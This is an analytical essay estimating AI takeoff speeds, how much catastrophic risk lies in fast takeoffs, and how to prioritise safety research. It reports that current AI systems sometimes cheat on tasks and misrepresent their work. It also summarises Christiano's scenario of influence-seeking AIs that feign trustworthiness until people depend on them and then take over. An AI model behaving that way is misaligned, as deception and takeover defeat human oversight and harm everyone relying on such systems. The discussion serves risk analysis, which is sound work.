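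Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR also finds that the research abilities of public models are improving quickly, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those abilities are getting harder to measure.

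Other evidence makes a fast takeoff seem less likely. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people have to step in when the systems can't complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Systems that do well on benchmarks also don't always make people more productive.

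These weaknesses are compatible with METR's estimate. An assistant that writes all the code and runs every experiment could make a laboratory much faster without having a good research idea. But the growth model applies only once AIs do all the work, including coming up with ideas, and today's systems still need human help. AIs do show some early signs of research judgement. In some situations, they predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main programme.

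The length of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on how quickly AIs' research judgement improves. If it keeps pace with their coding, AIs could soon take over the whole research process. If it lags, companies might spend years with very fast assistants but too few good ideas, and most of the acceleration would happen before AGI.

### Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last

Forecasters don't all measure takeoff between the same milestones. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts of the time between two milestones of its own (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is narrower than AGI, because the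 AI only has to be good at AI research. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

All the forecasters in the group think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. When they restrict their model to cases that match METR's estimate, the median date for the first is February 2027. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives the group's median for the second as July 2027. The five-month gap between these medians is not a proper forecast of the time between the milestones, but it gives an idea of the pace the group expects.

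Ronbodkin adapted the group's model so that AIs improve more slowly at one kind of judgement. AIs can practise predicting which small experiments will succeed at a larger scale, because they can check the answer. It is harder for them to learn whether a better test score reflects something people value, and ronbodkin assumes they improve at this only a sixth as fast. In the model, that assumption alone delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, but Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

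In the *AI 2027* scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at this rate the same takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

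| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* as written | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Within 2027 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, at 65% of that pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | About a year and a half |
| Lifland and colleagues, difference between medians | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About five months |
| Cotra, simple extrapolation | The pace of November 2026 | Superintelligence | Under a year |
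| Chan and colleagues, if *r* holds | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast as now | About a year and a half |

Chan and colleagues' calculation ends when research reaches a faster pace, which may happen before or after superintelligence. Cotra's forecast starts before AGI, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than the period she describes. The forecasts also aren't independent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay, and both she and their group relied heavily on METR's report.

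The forecast dates have also moved a great deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) records that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had barely changed, but three months later they had shortened sharply. The group now infers that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the fastest version of its model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. AI may be progressing faster than the forecasters expected, but a model that missed by this much could be wrong again, in either direction.

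Mowshowitz is more cautious about the date and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But he too expects much more capable systems to follow quickly once one exists, so the disagreement is more about when a takeoff would begin than about whether it would be short.

On this evidence, if nobody deliberately slows it, a takeoff from AGI to superintelligence seems roughly as likely as not to last less than about a year. Estimates of *r* mostly suggest acceleration, and AI already appears to be speeding up research. But the effect of limited compute is uncertain, and AIs still can't do all of the research without human help. Reasonable people could put the chance anywhere from 25% to 75%, though it would take much better evidence to justify 5% or 95%. Premise 1 can hold even if the chance is only 25%.

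### Fast but widely foreseen

Today's forecasts describe takeoffs as fast as those in the older scenarios but much less surprising. Anthropic has warned investors about the acceleration, METR has tried to measure it, and forecasters have published the year in which they expect it to become runaway. By Katja Grace's measure of discontinuities, a company that progresses at twice its earlier pace for a year ends up only one year ahead of the old trend, and people have time to notice during that year.

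The acceleration is still partly a surprise, because the AI Futures Project foresaw it but misjudged its timing, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence private. The argument that fast takeoffs are dangerous because nobody will see them coming therefore applies mainly to the public and to governments without access to that evidence. The argument that there will be too little time to fix faults also applies to the companies.

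Locality is harder to judge. METR's lower figure of 1.4, from the analysis that includes other companies' models, might mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than the field, but it might only reflect a different way of drawing the trend. OpenAI and Google also use AI in nearly all their research. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times as fast for the leaders alone, a four-month lag would come to equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

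The followers might not stay four months behind, though. They could automate their own research or copy the leaders. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. So a fast takeoff might let a single project pull ahead, but it might not, and the forecasts don't depend on that happening.

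## What share of the total risk lies in fast takeoffs?

The answer depends on three probabilities. Let *f* be the chance that takeoff is fast, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is fast, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if it is slow. A fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe then has probability *fa*, and a slow one that does has probability (1 − *f*)*b*. Fast takeoffs carry this share of the total risk:

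*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

Suppose *f* is 30% and *a* is 60%. Fast takeoffs then contribute 18 percentage points of risk. If *b* is 10%, slow takeoffs contribute 7 points, and the fast share is 72%. If *b* is 30%, slow takeoffs contribute 21 points, and the fast share falls to 46%. Someone who can't decide between the two values of *b* should average them before using the formula, which gives a fast share of 56%.

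Fast takeoffs carry most of the risk when *fa* > (1 − *f*)*b*. Dividing both sides by *fb* gives *a*/*b* > (1 − *f*)/*f*. For a given *f*, the share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so an optimist who puts them at 6% and 1% gets the same share as a pessimist who puts them at 60% and 10%. The table covers the range of *f* that seemed reasonable given the evidence about takeoff speed.

| How many times as dangerous a fast takeoff is | Fast share if *f* is 25% | Fast share if *f* is 50% | Fast share if *f* is 75% |
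|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 6 | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% | 97% |

If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, premise 3 holds as long as speed makes catastrophe even slightly more likely. If the chance of a fast takeoff is only 25%, the premise holds only if a fast takeoff is more than three times as likely as a slow one to cause catastrophe.

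### Where the line falls

Takeoffs can last any length of time, so someone has to choose a cutoff for "fast". The next table gives an invented set of beliefs under which the total risk is 35%.

| Length of takeoff | Chance of that length | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk | Share of risk in takeoffs of this length or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | 70% | 7 points | 20% |
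| 3 to 12 months | 20% | 55% | 11 points | 51% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 35% | 10.5 points | 81% |
| 3 to 10 years | 25% | 20% | 5 points | 96% |
| Over 10 years | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points | 100% |

For a person with these beliefs, fast takeoffs carry a fifth of the risk if "fast" means under three months, half if it means under a year, and four fifths if it means under three years. It would be clearer to give the takeoff length below which half of the risk lies, which here is just under a year.

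Real estimates of *f* also depend on where the line for a fast takeoff is drawn. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out between 2012 and 2014. They asked how soon after human-level AI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. These figures are too old to use as forecasts, but they show how much the choice of line can change the estimate.

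A slow takeoff can also include a very fast stretch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an 18-month takeoff, which counts as slow if the cutoff is one year. AI passes through the upper half of the ability range in the last three months, which contain three quarters of the danger. That result comes from the growth and danger curves Gan chose. But if real takeoffs look like this, some of the risk in slow takeoffs comes from the same lack of time that makes people fear fast ones.

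### More time to go wrong

A slow takeoff gives people longer to find faults, but it also exposes them to dangerous AIs for longer. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given ability, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model, which doesn't depend on how long the advance takes.

The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that an 18-month takeoff carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and Gan assumes that the two kinds of danger are equal. People then have a 50% chance of surviving each kind and a 25% chance of surviving both. If the takeoff lasted twice as long and nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, people would have to survive the monthly kind twice, so their chance of survival would fall to 12.5% and the risk would rise to about 88%.

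People would probably learn something. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later danger. But extra time doesn't make *b* small unless people use it well, and some writers have described ways they might fail to.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano described two such failures in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought fast progress would make both worse, but wrote that he was scared even if people had several years.

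In the first, AIs get better at achieving what people can measure, which gradually diverges from what people want. Developers train AIs by trial and error against a score, and reported crime is easier to score than actual crime. An AI that runs a police force might therefore learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world gets more complicated, they need AIs to help with this, and they train those AIs against measurable scores too.

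People do get richer for a while, which makes it hard to tell that anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Eventually, human reasoning can't compete with systems that have learned to manipulate people, and humanity loses its influence over the future without any AI having set out to seize power.

The second failure does end in an AI takeover. Training might produce some AIs that want influence for its own sake. They would perform well in training because that gets people to rely on them. If developers then favour the AIs that seem most trustworthy, they also reward influence-seeking AIs that are good at appearing trustworthy. These AIs would behave well as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Once people depend on those systems too much to recover, the AIs would have more to gain by turning on them than by continuing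 to behave well.

Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a cyberattack or some other crisis, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also happen without bloodshed, for example if generals gave an order and found that their automated army ignored it.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano said he thought people would most likely avoid both failures. If the first did happen, he expected an outright takeover to follow fairly soon, perhaps within a year, mainly because AI progress would be extremely fast by then. So even his gradual story may end in a short takeoff, and not all of the risk he described belongs in *b*.

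### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor AIs that conspire against people. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people to run. About 60% of US output goes to workers, which gives people money to spend, so companies make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

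If AIs do all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. Wages will disappear, and most people will lose their power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. An automated police force won't refuse orders, and it may be able to stop a protest before it starts.

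Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people might stay comfortable while losing any say in what happens, and a more severe one, in which AIs might outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. The loss would be worldwide and permanent, so Kulveit and colleagues count it as an existential catastrophe. AIs would end up with most of the power without having seized it, and giving each AI the goals its owner intended would not be enough to prevent this.

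### Collapse without a takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a third route, which doesn't require AGI. In this scenario, many smaller harms from AI could weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example takes place in 2035. Faked videos and mass surveillance have destroyed public trust, automated trading has made markets unstable, and household devices have given hackers a way into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are unable to stop. Civilisation collapses without any AI taking over.

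Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but it doesn't show that people could never rebuild. She sees no inherent reason to consider this route less likely than a sudden catastrophe, though she says the idea needs more support and suggests testing it with simulations.

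Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account enough for public resistance. Both describe feedback that makes the danger worse, but not feedback that might limit it, such as protests and political movements. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank, so they might turn against AI well before they lose the power to stop it.

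This is a reason to lower *b* more than *a*, because political movements need time to grow. But Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička also expects that resistance could lead to serious social conflict, which has its own dangers.

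### Which catastrophes belong in *b*

A catastrophe that unfolds slowly can follow a fast takeoff. If AI became superintelligent in six months and did exactly what its owners wanted, companies and governments could still stop needing people over the next twenty years. Gradual disempowerment would then add to both *a* and *b*.

In the first example, *f* is 30% and the risk of catastrophe is 60% in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one. If those figures cover only AI takeover, fast takeoffs carry 72% of that risk. If catastrophe also includes gradual disempowerment, and a fifth of the slow takeoffs that avoid an AI takeover end that way, *b* rises to 28% and the fast share drops to 48%. If a fifth of the fast takeoffs that avoid an AI takeover end the same way, *a* rises to 68% and the fast share rises to 51%. So premise 3 can depend on whether "catastrophe" covers more than AI takeover, and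 on whether a fast takeoff that goes well at first stays safe afterwards.

Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't fit the formula well, because society might collapse before anyone builds AGI. There would then be no takeoff, fast or slow. Counting such a collapse as part of the total risk from AI would further lower the share that comes from fast takeoffs.

### What researchers have estimated

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Seventy-five answered. The first scenario, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more were the failures Christiano had described the year before. The last two were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate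 misuse of AI.

The five scenarios received similar median shares, between 10% and 12.5% each, while "other" received 20%. But individual researchers disagreed a great deal. Nearly two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, yet at least one gave each scenario 70% or more. They also weren't confident in their answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant completely uncertain. Their estimates of the overall risk ran from 0.1% to 100%, with a median of about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

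We can't tell from the survey what share of the risk these researchers placed in fast takeoffs. Only the *Superintelligence* scenario specified speed, and it also required a single AI to pull ahead. Influence-seeking AIs could also take over during a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff could start a war, so the share for *Superintelligence* is closer to a minimum for fast takeoffs than to an estimate. The categories also overlapped, since some of the catastrophes researchers described under "other" were variations on the first three scenarios.

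The results show that by 2020 the field no longer agreed that one sudden takeover was the main danger. About 69% of the researchers had lowered their estimate for *Superintelligence* since they entered the field. They may have lowered it because other dangers came to seem more likely, without changing their minds about takeoff speed.

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 includes separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe in fast and slow takeoffs. The closest is a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

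A fivefold difference would be enough for premise 3 if more than one takeoff in six is fast, but the survey's slow and rapid scenarios differ mostly in when AGI arrives. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. A world that reaches AGI in 2045 could still go from there to superintelligence in three months. The experts also counted only deaths, so they would have left out a peaceful but permanent loss of human influence.

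Gan uses published judgements from the AI Futures Project, which come closer to *a* and *b*. The group thinks the risk from a full-speed takeoff is 75%, and that it would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government enforced a limit. Gan treats these measures as a year's pause, which would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30. On these figures, the shorter takeoff is just under twice as dangerous, and fast takeoffs would carry most of the risk if *f* is above 35%.

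This comparison is also imperfect, because the rules would make companies more careful as well as slower, so the lower risk isn't due only to the delay. Both takeoffs also last longer than a year, though the group measures them from when AI fully automates software engineering, which would probably happen before AGI. Even so, going by these figures, the ratio seems nearer to two than to ten.

### How well "most" holds up

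If the line between fast and slow takeoffs is set at about a year, the two are about equally likely, and a fast takeoff is twice as dangerous, then fast takeoffs carry two thirds of the risk. That seems a reasonable central guess, but the uncertainty is large. The share falls to a third if *f* is 25% and a fast takeoff is only one and a half times as dangerous, and rises to over nine tenths if *f* is 75% and a fast takeoff is four times as dangerous. Premise 3 is more likely true than false if "catastrophe" means an AI takeover. If it also includes gradual disempowerment and social collapse, it is unclear whether the premise holds, because nobody has good estimates of how likely those are.

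The claim that fast takeoffs carry most of the risk rests mainly on recent forecasts that a fast takeoff is fairly likely. There is much less evidence that speed makes catastrophe many times more likely, as the claim would require if fast takeoffs were unlikely. If the chance of a fast takeoff were only one in ten, for example, a fast takeoff would have to be more than nine times as dangerous as a slower one to account for most of the risk. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's survey nor the AI Futures Project's figures suggest a difference that large.

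## Does early safety work count for more if takeoff is fast?

Even someone who doubts that fast takeoffs carry most of the risk may have a reason to work on them first, because that work may be more neglected. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in 2014. They expected the danger to look imminent in a slow takeoff, so society might support safety research at least as strongly as it supports work on climate change, and total support could grow hundreds of times over. A fast takeoff would end before that help arrived, so one more early researcher would make a much larger difference than in a slow takeoff.

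Cotton-Barratt and Ord added that researchers in a slow takeoff would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. They accepted that some research goes better when people can build on one another's results over many years, but they expected the quantity of late work to outweigh this advantage. They advised technical researchers to focus on fast takeoffs, but also urged people to push for a slow one where they could.

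### The value of one more year of work

How much the next researcher adds depends on how quickly returns diminish. People often assume that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work lowers the risk by the same amount. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 would then help as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Thomas Kwa explains in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) and the discussion below it why this is a sensible guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If the solution might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling within that range has about the same chance of being the one that reaches it.

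Let *N* be all the safety work that people do in a given kind of takeoff, including work they do later. With logarithmic returns, the total benefit is *k* × ln *N*, where *k* measures tractability, and one more unit of work adds *k*/*N*. That unit is useful only if this kind of takeoff happens, which has probability *p*. So its value is

*p* × *k* / *N*.

This restates the earlier comparison of risk times tractability. Here *k* already reflects how dangerous the takeoff is, because work can't remove much risk if there isn't much.

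Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% chance and a slow one a 90% chance, and people do 100 times as much safety work in the slow one. If *k* is the same in both, one more unit of work is worth 0.1 × *k*/*N* for the fast takeoff and 0.9 × *k*/(100*N*) for the slow one, so it is worth about eleven times as much for the fast takeoff. Work on the fast takeoff is worth less only if its *k* is less than 9% of the *k* for the slow one.

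Ord, one of the two authors, holds roughly these beliefs about speed. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. Someone who agrees with him could still prioritize fast takeoffs, but only if the gap in the amount of work is large. The table shows how many times as valuable a unit of work on fast takeoffs is when *k* is equal.

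| Safety work in a slow takeoff compared with a fast one | 10% chance of a fast takeoff | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 11 | 33 | 100 |
| 10 times as much | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 times as much | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |

Kwa's essay suggests how far apart two values of *k* can be. He assumes that a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, while a single doubling would solve one that was ten times more tractable. He thinks most problems that people seriously consider fall between these extremes. An elevenfold difference in *k* between fast and slow takeoffs is therefore possible, but it needs a specific explanation, such as researchers having no plan for tackling one of them.

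The result is more sensitive to the shape of the curve. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, treats returns to its grants as "logarithmic by default". But in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with returns that diminish much more slowly, in proportion to *N*<sup>−0.375</sup>. On that curve, 100 times as much work makes the next unit only 5.6 times less valuable. In the 10% example, work on fast takeoffs would then be worth about 0.6 times as much as work on slow ones, and the recommendation would be wrong. Work on fast takeoffs is worth more only if returns diminish faster than about *N*<sup>−0.48</sup>. Returns to research on a single hard problem probably diminish faster than GiveWell's, because GiveWell mostly recommends global health programmes, which can often repeat the same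 intervention in a new place.

Returns can also start low. A reader of Kwa's essay pointed out that raising spending on a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing, because nobody could make and distribute billions of doses for that amount. If alignment also needs some minimum amount of work and a fast takeoff leaves no time to do it, one more researcher adds almost nothing in that scenario, however neglected alignment is. Someone raised a similar worry with Cotton-Barratt and Ord, asking whether their argument depended on how hard alignment is. The reply was that this calls for only a modest adjustment, because nobody knows the difficulty well enough to say where the field is on the returns curve.

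### What researchers should do in each case

Neglectedness also affects which research is worth doing. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Shlegeris used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI becomes very important to the world before AGI arrives. If it doesn't, he argued, the danger of an AI takeover will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. Their job would be to find the technical problems that someone has to solve and try to solve them.

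In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems will first appear as faults in ordinary products, and companies will pay large numbers of people to fix them. Shlegeris compared today's researchers' position to a strange collaboration with these later engineers, who will be more numerous but perhaps not cautious enough. The early researchers should work on what the engineers will neglect, so choosing a project requires forecasting which dangers will become obvious, when, and to whom.

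Shlegeris's own example was a family of proposals in which people use AIs to help judge other AIs' answers, for instance by having two AIs debate. He had once thought only alignment researchers would come up with these ideas, but he came to believe that any company training a powerful AI would try the simple versions anyway. The early researchers' contribution was an analysis of where such methods stop working.

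One reader replied that people should keep tackling the technical problem directly even if they are sure takeoff will be slow. A takeoff that lasts *N* years is too short if the research takes *N* + 1. Adding people doesn't always speed up the research, because some steps can't start until others are finished. Other developers then have to accept the result and put it into practice, and the reader noted that scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics. An early proof that nobody can make AGI safe with current methods would also be worth far more than a late one, since it is easier to abandon a technology before everyone has it.

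This is a good reason to start early, but it weakens the case for favouring fast takeoffs. Suppose a line of research needs ten years of consecutive steps. Even the thousands of people who join during a slow, three-year takeoff can't finish it, so the work is about equally neglected whether takeoff is fast or slow. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and *k*. With a 10% chance of a fast takeoff and equal *k*, slow takeoffs get nine times as much weight. In practice a researcher may not have to choose, because a result that takes ten years to reach could be useful at either speed.

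It is unclear how long such sequences are. In another 2014 essay, for the Global Priorities Project, Ord said this was the consideration he was least certain of, and that examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. He was more concerned that early researchers can't see what they are preparing for. He thought that specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it could easily address the wrong risk or use the wrong approach.

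Under logarithmic returns, a discount like this strengthens the case for prioritizing fast takeoffs. If nearly all the work in a fast takeoff is early work, the discount shrinks everyone's contribution equally, and one more year still increases the total by the same proportion. In a slow takeoff, later years are ten times as valuable as an early year, so an extra early year adds proportionally less, and the elevenfold advantage in the example becomes about 110-fold. This assumes that badly aimed research makes slower progress, but it might make none.

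Ord concluded that early effort should go mostly into recruiting, raising money and finding better priorities. He thought an hour of early recruitment could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. But he assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, which left plenty of time for that early effort to produce results. If a fast takeoff begins in 2027, someone who joins the field today will barely have finished training. Today's researchers can also study systems that may closely resemble the ones that start the takeoff, so specific research should lose much less value by being done early than it did in 2014.

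### The field in 2026

The field was tiny when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote about it. A reader of Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) recalled at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic AI risk in 2015. For 2025, McAleese counted about 600 full-time staff in technical safety and another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year. He estimated the figures from team pages and published work. Another reader, judging from his past revisions, thought he might be missing a third to a half of the people.

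Companies' own safety teams are hard to count. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Parmy Olson's 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson counted about 373 people focused on AI safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's list includes only 85 technical safety researchers at the first three companies. Olson and McAleese probably used different definitions, but safety staff are a small part of these companies on either count.

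Published research has grown faster than these headcounts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 34 of the papers accepted in 2020 at the conferences it studied, or 0.5%, were about AI safety. In 2025 there were 1,282, or 6.4%, and all but 27 appeared at mainstream conferences. This growth is closer to Shlegeris's slow takeoff, in which the wider research community takes up the problem.

Funding has grown even faster over the past two years. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for a single new alignment organisation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving this year adds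 up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the totals exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

Public alarm has also arrived early. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, attention to that risk surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected concern to spread like this during a slow takeoff, but it has begun to spread before any takeoff because AI short of AGI is already powerful enough to frighten people. How neglected a fast takeoff is therefore depends on how long it lasts and on how long and visible the approach to it has been. The seven-month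 takeoff at the five companies, for example, would begin after three years of public warning.

Even so, if a fast takeoff started now, the field would be small compared with what it could become. Funding takes time to produce research. Coefficient Giving says that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, and that its own staff time is now the main limit on what it can achieve. A three-month takeoff would end before most new grantees had filled their posts.

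If the safety field had always grown by 21% a year, it would have done roughly 3,100 researcher-years of work by the time it reached 600 researchers. A three-month takeoff would add 150 at that size, while a five-year takeoff in which the field averaged ten times that size would add 30,000. Including the earlier work, the total by the end of the slow takeoff would be about ten times the total by the end of the fast one, far short of the hundreds of times that Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested. Reaching 100 times would take more than 60,000 researchers working for five years, several times the combined staff of the four companies Olson studied.

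If the gap is tenfold, *k* is equal, and the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, the two kinds of work are about equally valuable. If the chance is 50%, which is closer to what current forecasts support, work on fast takeoffs is ten times as valuable. So the recommendation still holds, but mainly because fast takeoffs now look much more likely.

### Would AIs swamp the early work?

The calculation leaves out the AIs, which could do a great deal of research even in three months. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if the AIs were as good as human experts. If such a company used 1% of this capacity for safety research, it would add a million researcher-years in five years. Even in three months it would add 50,000, about 16 times as much as people had done before the takeoff.

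| Total work, in researcher-years | Three-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeoff | 3,100 | 3,100 | 1 |
| With people's work during the takeoff | 3,300 | 33,000 | 10 |
| With AIs' work during the takeoff | 53,000 | 1,030,000 | 19 |

On these assumptions, working on fast takeoffs keeps its advantage even with the AIs, because a longer takeoff gives them more time too. But the AIs make early human work much less valuable in both cases. One more researcher-year today adds about 1/16 as much in the fast takeoff as it would without the AIs, and about 1/31 as much in the slow one. Someone who believes this might conclude that early research hardly matters at any takeoff speed.

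The table adds AI work to human work, which may be a mistake. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts this with a view in which people increasingly direct and judge research that AIs carry out. The better people understand the subject, the more use they can make of the AIs, so the two contributions multiply. Improving human understanding by 1% then raises total output by 1%, whether there are a thousand AIs or a million. With logarithmic returns, this means the amount of AI labour doesn't affect the value of early human work, and the comparison between fast and slow takeoffs goes back to the tenfold ratio for human work alone.

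AIs can already replace people on some alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that each tried to reduce one known fault at a time in a model, such as deception or flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, since each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The faults were also ones that researchers can measure with existing tests.

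Other parts of alignment have no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe when it isn't, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Someone has to decide what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable. Training AIs to satisfy human reviewers makes this worse, because the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. The AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

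More research does little to solve this problem. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same assumption and are wrong only if it is false, the chance is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more shared errors than human research, because the AIs may be copies of one model. A million researcher-years from such a workforce could be worth much less than the table implies.

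Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that developers have strong commercial reasons to find ways to check AIs' work in other sciences, and that alignment research could benefit from these methods. But he warns that AIs may automate research on their own capabilities first. In an intelligence explosion, the methods could then arrive after most of the time for alignment research had passed. In a five-year takeoff, the same delay might use up only a small part of the available time.

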